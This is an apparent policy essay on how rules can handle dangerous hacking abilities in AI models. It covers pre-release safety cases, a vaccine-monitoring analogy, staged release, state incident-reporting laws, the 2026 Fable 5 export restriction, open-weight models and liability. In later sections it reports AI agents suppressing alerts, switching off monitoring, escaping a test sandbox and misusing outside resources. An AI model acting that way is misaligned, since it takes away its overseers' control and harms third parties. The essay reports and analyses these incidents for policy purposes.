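Narayanan and Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on information the model doesn't have, such as whether the person asking about a flaw owns the computer. Examining the model alone can't settle this, so they would put most of the effort into downstream defences, such as email filters and faster repair of software. They also argue that restricting powerful models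 to a few approved companies makes society more fragile, because many people would depend on those companies' security. Painter worries about compliance, because some companies near the frontier had fewer than 30 employees and might have to stop all other work to meet the strictest security requirements.

This is a good argument against treating a hacking score as a measure of harm, but it is less convincing about timing, because defences further along need time to adapt. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Even people who prefer resilience to restriction have a reason to want a test before release, because the results would help defenders prepare.

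A safety case falls between these positions. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The developer breaks that claim into narrower ones, lists the ways an attacker might use the model to do serious harm, works out which tasks the attacker would need help with, and tests the model on easier versions of those tasks. If the model fails the easier versions even when testers try thoroughly to draw out its abilities, it should fail the real ones.

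Any step in this argument can be wrong. The developer may have left out a kind of attack, or a task that looks easier to people may be harder for a model. But a reviewer can see each assumption and ask for evidence. In a safety case for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic would have had to state its assumption that attackers would use standard tools, and a reviewer could have challenged it.

When a model clearly has a dangerous ability, a safety case can also rest on safeguards and monitoring. Someone still has to decide how convincing the argument must be, but it only has to show that a specific group of attackers probably couldn't do a specific kind of harm. This is difficult, but it avoids having to prove that an ability is absent, which is impossible.

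### The comparison with drug approval

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that Trump's order rules out an "FDA for AI", named after the US agency that approves medicines, while building the kind of benchmark that a mandatory system would need. Medicine regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The FDA doesn't require proof that a drug has no rare side effects, because a trial of a few thousand people can't provide it, just as a few thousand clean prompts can't prove that a model has no rare failures. Approval therefore comes with continued monitoring.

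One example is RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated children developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated children. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of those six cases would still fall in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time, so the trials gave only weak evidence that the vaccine caused the condition. The manufacturer listed it as a possible side effect, and health officials watched for it.

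By early July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national reporting system had received 15 reports. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated children. A full course was three doses, so at least 500,000 children had received the vaccine. At that rate, about 50 extra cases would be expected. The system had probably received reports of only a minority of them, but these were enough to prompt the recommendation to suspend the vaccine.

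Once wide use of the first rotavirus vaccine had revealed the harm, regulators knew what to look for, and the makers of the next two vaccines each tested for it before approval in a larger trial, with more than 60,000 infants. Similarly, once someone discovers a new way of using a model to attack networks, it should be possible to test later models for it before release. But caution also delayed protection against a virus that was killing several hundred thousand children a year, mostly in poor countries, where the benefit of even an imperfect vaccine might have far exceeded its risk. The replacements did not arrive in the United States until 2006.

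The comparison with vaccines is less reassuring when people intend the harm. The risk that a vaccine will cause a blockage in a child stays about the same from one year to the next, because nobody is trying to cause one. Attackers search for ways to do harm with a model, and when one group finds a good scaffold, others can copy it, so a risk estimate from the first month may be far too low by the sixth. Attackers also hide their successes, whereas doctors have good reason to report a sick child.

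RotaShield took ten months to reach 1.5 million doses, which gave officials time to notice a pattern before most American infants had received it. A popular model can reach more people than that on its first day. However, Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 worldwide within hours, faster than any manufacturer could recover vaccine from thousands of clinics. Open weights spread as quickly as any software, and nobody can recall them.

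A vaccine's side effects also affect the people who take it, usually one at a time, so 15 reports could serve as a warning. But one person with a capable model could damage a hospital network that thousands of patients depend on. If the first case is a disaster, monitoring after release can't prevent it, so more of the work has to happen before release.

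## Rules for abilities discovered after release

Even good tests will miss some abilities, so rules also have to work after a model is released. They work only if someone notices the ability in time and someone still has the power to act on it.

### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release means giving a model to a few selected users first and widening access in steps. OpenAI tried a version of this with GPT-2 in 2019. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it published the smallest of four sizes in February and the largest in November, and watched for misuse in between. But anyone could download each size once it was published, so OpenAI could not have taken it back if people misused it. OpenAI didn't control the timetable either, because two researchers from Brown University posted their own copy of the largest size in August.

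GPT-3's invitation-only test worked better. If Sharif Shameem was the user Amodei had in mind, an outsider discovered that the model could build websites while the group of testers was still small. OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, so it could have shut off access if the ability had been dangerous.

In April 2026, Anthropic applied the idea to hacking through Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They have code and networks that no tester could fully reproduce, so together they try the model on more varied problems than a laboratory would. Anthropic knows who they are and can withdraw access from any of them.

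Knowing who the users are helps because a lot of security work looks like crime. Companies hire specialists to break into their networks and find weaknesses, and those specialists would ask a model for much the same help as a thief would. In its list of what Fable 5's filters cover, Anthropic says it expects to block such work "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". Vetting customers supplies some of the information that, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, a model usually lacks.

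Vetting can be strict or loose. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, also takes individual security workers who prove their identity. A larger group will try more things, but it is more likely to include someone who lies about their intentions or loses their password.

One objection is that the wrong people get access. Large firms with security teams receive the model early, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have to wait. A vendor's approval also doesn't make a business ready to use such a model, as Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control*. Governments can narrow the group further. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Mythos 5 became available again in late June, the US government had approved only a set of American organisations, and partners abroad were still waiting.

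Another objection is that a few dozen organisations make too few attempts, but if 50 partners each ran 1,000 sessions a day, to use invented figures, they would reach a million in 20 days. The partners' purposes may be a more serious limit. A bank's engineers will ask the model to find holes in the bank's software, but not to extort the bank's customers. The programme is therefore better at showing how well a model finds flaws than at revealing criminal uses that nobody has thought of.

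A staged release gives defenders time, but this helps only if they repair the flaws they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed seven months after the programme began. The list may lag behind actual repairs, but a less restricted model could later find any flaws that remain open.

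### Monitoring and incident reports

Once a model is generally available, its developer has to learn about new abilities mainly by monitoring its use, which requires records. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it requires 30 days' retention of customers' data for that model, even though this harms its relations with customers. Staff can use the records to connect requests that look harmless individually, but if an attacker spreads the work over several months, the records may show only part of it.

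Models can also interfere with the monitoring. California's attorney general says OpenAI disclosed in October that it had discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

When a developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, the law may require it to tell the government. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

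Suppose a customer tells a developer that its model, with a new scaffold, can break into the systems that move money between banks, and that nobody has yet done it. Under SB 53, this would probably not be a critical safety incident. The statute covers three kinds of event that involve actual harm:

- death or injury resulting from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights
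- death or injury resulting from a loss of control over the model
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about

The statute also covers one kind of event that involves no harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Because this clause depends on the model's conduct, a model that openly does whatever a user asks could have an alarming new ability without triggering it.

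Even a real attack might not meet the statute's definition of a catastrophic risk, which has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For hacking, the statute refers to a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight". In the 2025 espionage campaign, human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, so a lawyer could argue that even a much more destructive version fell outside the definition.

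KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack. KQED gives two reasons: the attack caused no death, injury or catastrophe, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is debatable, because the exclusion applies only to the clause on deception and only to tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. But the state would still have had to show that the agents both deceived OpenAI and evaded its controls.

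The reports go to a state office, which will publish only anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. KQED points out that California has stricter rules for stolen personal data, which require a hacked company to disclose the breach.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An ability discovered after release could still have legal consequences under this duty, but only as far as the developer has chosen to cover such abilities in its framework. In an early test of the duty, reported by Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this.

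New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Lawmakers amended the Act to follow California's law closely, so it mostly speeds up reporting and does little to widen what developers must report. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could ask what a company has learned about a model since its release, whether or not anyone has been hurt, but annual audits are slow compared with the spread of a new scaffold.

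The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to covering discoveries that have caused no harm. A signatory must update its report to the European Commission's AI Office if it has reason to think that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example because new tools, more computing effort or new ways of using the model have changed what it can do. This rule fits the bank example much better than SB 53 does. An American law could adopt the same rule, but it would need a threshold, because users discover minor new abilities all the time. The first report should also be confidential, since a public description of how to bring out the ability would help attackers.

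### Withdrawing a model

A government or developer that learns of a dangerous ability can try to withdraw the model. The best example is the restriction of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, although the discovery that led to it was about safeguards rather than a new ability. Everyone involved already knew that the underlying model was very good at hacking.

Anthropic released the models on June 9. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and, according to the company, cited national security without giving specifics. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found the gap in Fable 5's safeguards, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told lawmakers that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination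 of the model", S&P Global reported.

The legal basis was weaker than the speed of the withdrawal might suggest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the Commerce Department's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. It was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals of every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

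The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its parameters. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from this rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

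The government might reply that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. The order's legal backing is "novel and uncertain", according to Harvard Law Review. Rozenshtein found the legal case at least plausible, partly because a dangerous answer might count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted whether existing law covered it. One customer sued over the order on June 23, and the government lifted it a week later.

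The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company also agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's list of these includes earlier government access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

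The withdrawal probably didn't make anyone much safer. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company has an interest in saying so, but if its results are right, attackers could have used another model. Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 for defence, lost access to it for at least two weeks. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

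Anthropic objected that no developer could release anything if a narrow gap in the safeguards justified a recall. Before the launch, the company, two governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic still expected people to find gaps. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for how serious a gap is. The score depends on how far the gap takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it.

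If a gap adds nothing to what attackers already have, it scores zero and the scoring stops. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed it just before then would have scored high, but one that reveals it today would score zero because every security scanner already detects it. A scale like this could have prevented the June withdrawal if both sides had accepted it in advance and the government had confirmed Anthropic's results. Its weakness, shared by any standard based on added danger, is that the score falls as competitors release stronger models.

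### Models that nobody can withdraw

With open weights, even a government can't undo a release, but tests can still help people prepare for it.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then examined its hacking ability together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before that deadline.

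Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in one of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed. The testers had given it initial access to a deliberately vulnerable network. The Decoder quotes AISI's conclusion that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Leading American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

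A small company could learn from these results that attackers would soon have a free tool capable of exploiting neglected networks, and that large, well-defended organisations had somewhat longer to prepare. But neither institute could have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing the weights if the results had been worse. Moonshot's custom licence is unlikely to deter criminals, though it may restrain businesses.

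*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training data for its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general programming skills. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the new model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest one. Moonshot may have kept its word, since Mythos 5 was no longer the strongest model by then. The new model might also have done better with the missing data about hacking. But the result suggests that removing such data doesn't keep hacking ability low when a model is very good at programming.

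The result also roughly measures how much time Glasswing gained. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners in June, and about five months later anyone could download a model that matched it on these tests. This agrees with AISI's July estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

### Liability and what a company could have known

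Courts can also make companies pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to be careful beforehand. A company sued over an ability it hadn't discovered would probably say that no one could have known about it, which can be a good defence. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), a lawsuit against a maker of asbestos products for failing to warn people, the California Supreme Court allowed the company to argue that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the danger.

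The EU's new product liability directive contains a similar defence and covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered when the product went on sale or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. This could make a large difference for AI, because a company that runs a model on its own computers stays in control of it for years. A danger that nobody could have found at release may become one that the company should have found later. However, only individuals can bring claims under the directive, so a hacked company couldn't use it.

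In a negligence case, a court asks whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk. The defendant needs to have been able to foresee only the general kind of accident, not its details. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver hit a roadside phone booth, and the man inside said he couldn't get the door open. The California Supreme Court applied this rule and sent his case against the phone company to a jury.

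Amodei gave his warning in public in 2023, so it would be awkward for an AI company to say that "no one could have known". If a company unknowingly released a model that was good at cyberattacks and someone used it to shut down a hospital, the company might be surprised by the particular attack but not by the general danger. By using that defence, it would in effect admit that it had released the model knowing that it couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous.

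The company might win a negligence case even if the harm was foreseeable, because the victim also has to show that the company took too little care. On the weak reading of Amodei's argument, better tests would have found the ability, so the victim can argue that the company should have run them. On the strong reading, no test would have found it, so the victim can only criticise the decision to release the model.

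California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, concerns testing rather than release, but it also depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

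According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, investigators learned far more from their inquiry than they were likely to learn from SB 53's incident reports.

The state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it doesn't have to prove ordinary negligence. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged practices. Foreseeability matters because the state says OpenAI knowingly endangered the public while assuring people that its tests were under strict control. As evidence, the state points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

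OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. The first point may help OpenAI argue that it was no less careful than its competitors, but not that the attack was unforeseeable, because OpenAI could have expected a problem that every major lab had identified.

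The state's allegation about the missed signs is its strongest because it concerns these agents in this environment. Years of general warnings are weaker evidence, and companies may stop publishing such warnings if they expect them to be used in lawsuits. Relying on the allegation that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing could likewise discourage thorough tests, since testers have good reason to remove safeguards. A court could avoid this by focusing on whether OpenAI contained and supervised the tests properly.

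Liability also requires a defendant who can pay and whom a court can reach. A victim might never learn which model an attacker used. If the model was open-weight and developed abroad, an American judgment against its developer could be impossible to enforce.

### When discovery comes too late

All these measures take time, and a reporting deadline can't stop an attack that is over before the report is due. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run through Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network, took 15.4 hours. At that pace, an attacker could break into 23 such networks, one after another, in the 15 days that California allows for an incident report, and four in New York's 72 hours. Running many copies at once would be faster. These figures are only illustrative, because real networks may well be harder to break into.

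For severe harms, this is a strong argument for acting before release. However, delaying one company's model protects people only until someone else releases a comparable one. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a government that keeps a closed model off the market has roughly that long before people can get the same ability without safeguards. Defenders' work during those months may matter more than the exact length of the delay.

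AISI says the gap between closed and open models gives advance notice of when an ability will become available without the protections that closed developers can apply. To use that notice, officials would have to tell hospitals, utilities and software maintainers what the newest closed models can do, and help them fix the most important flaws before an open model catches up. Defenders also need capable models. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off OpenAI's agents.

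Maintainers currently fix flaws much more slowly than they are discovered. If they fixed 217 in the seven months to November, they averaged about 31 a month, and at that rate the other 4,866 would take about 13 years. The pace will probably improve, since models can also write repairs, but somebody still has to check each repair and persuade users to install it. Paying for that work may do more good than another month of delay.

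Preparation offers less protection against biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and much longer to reach everyone.
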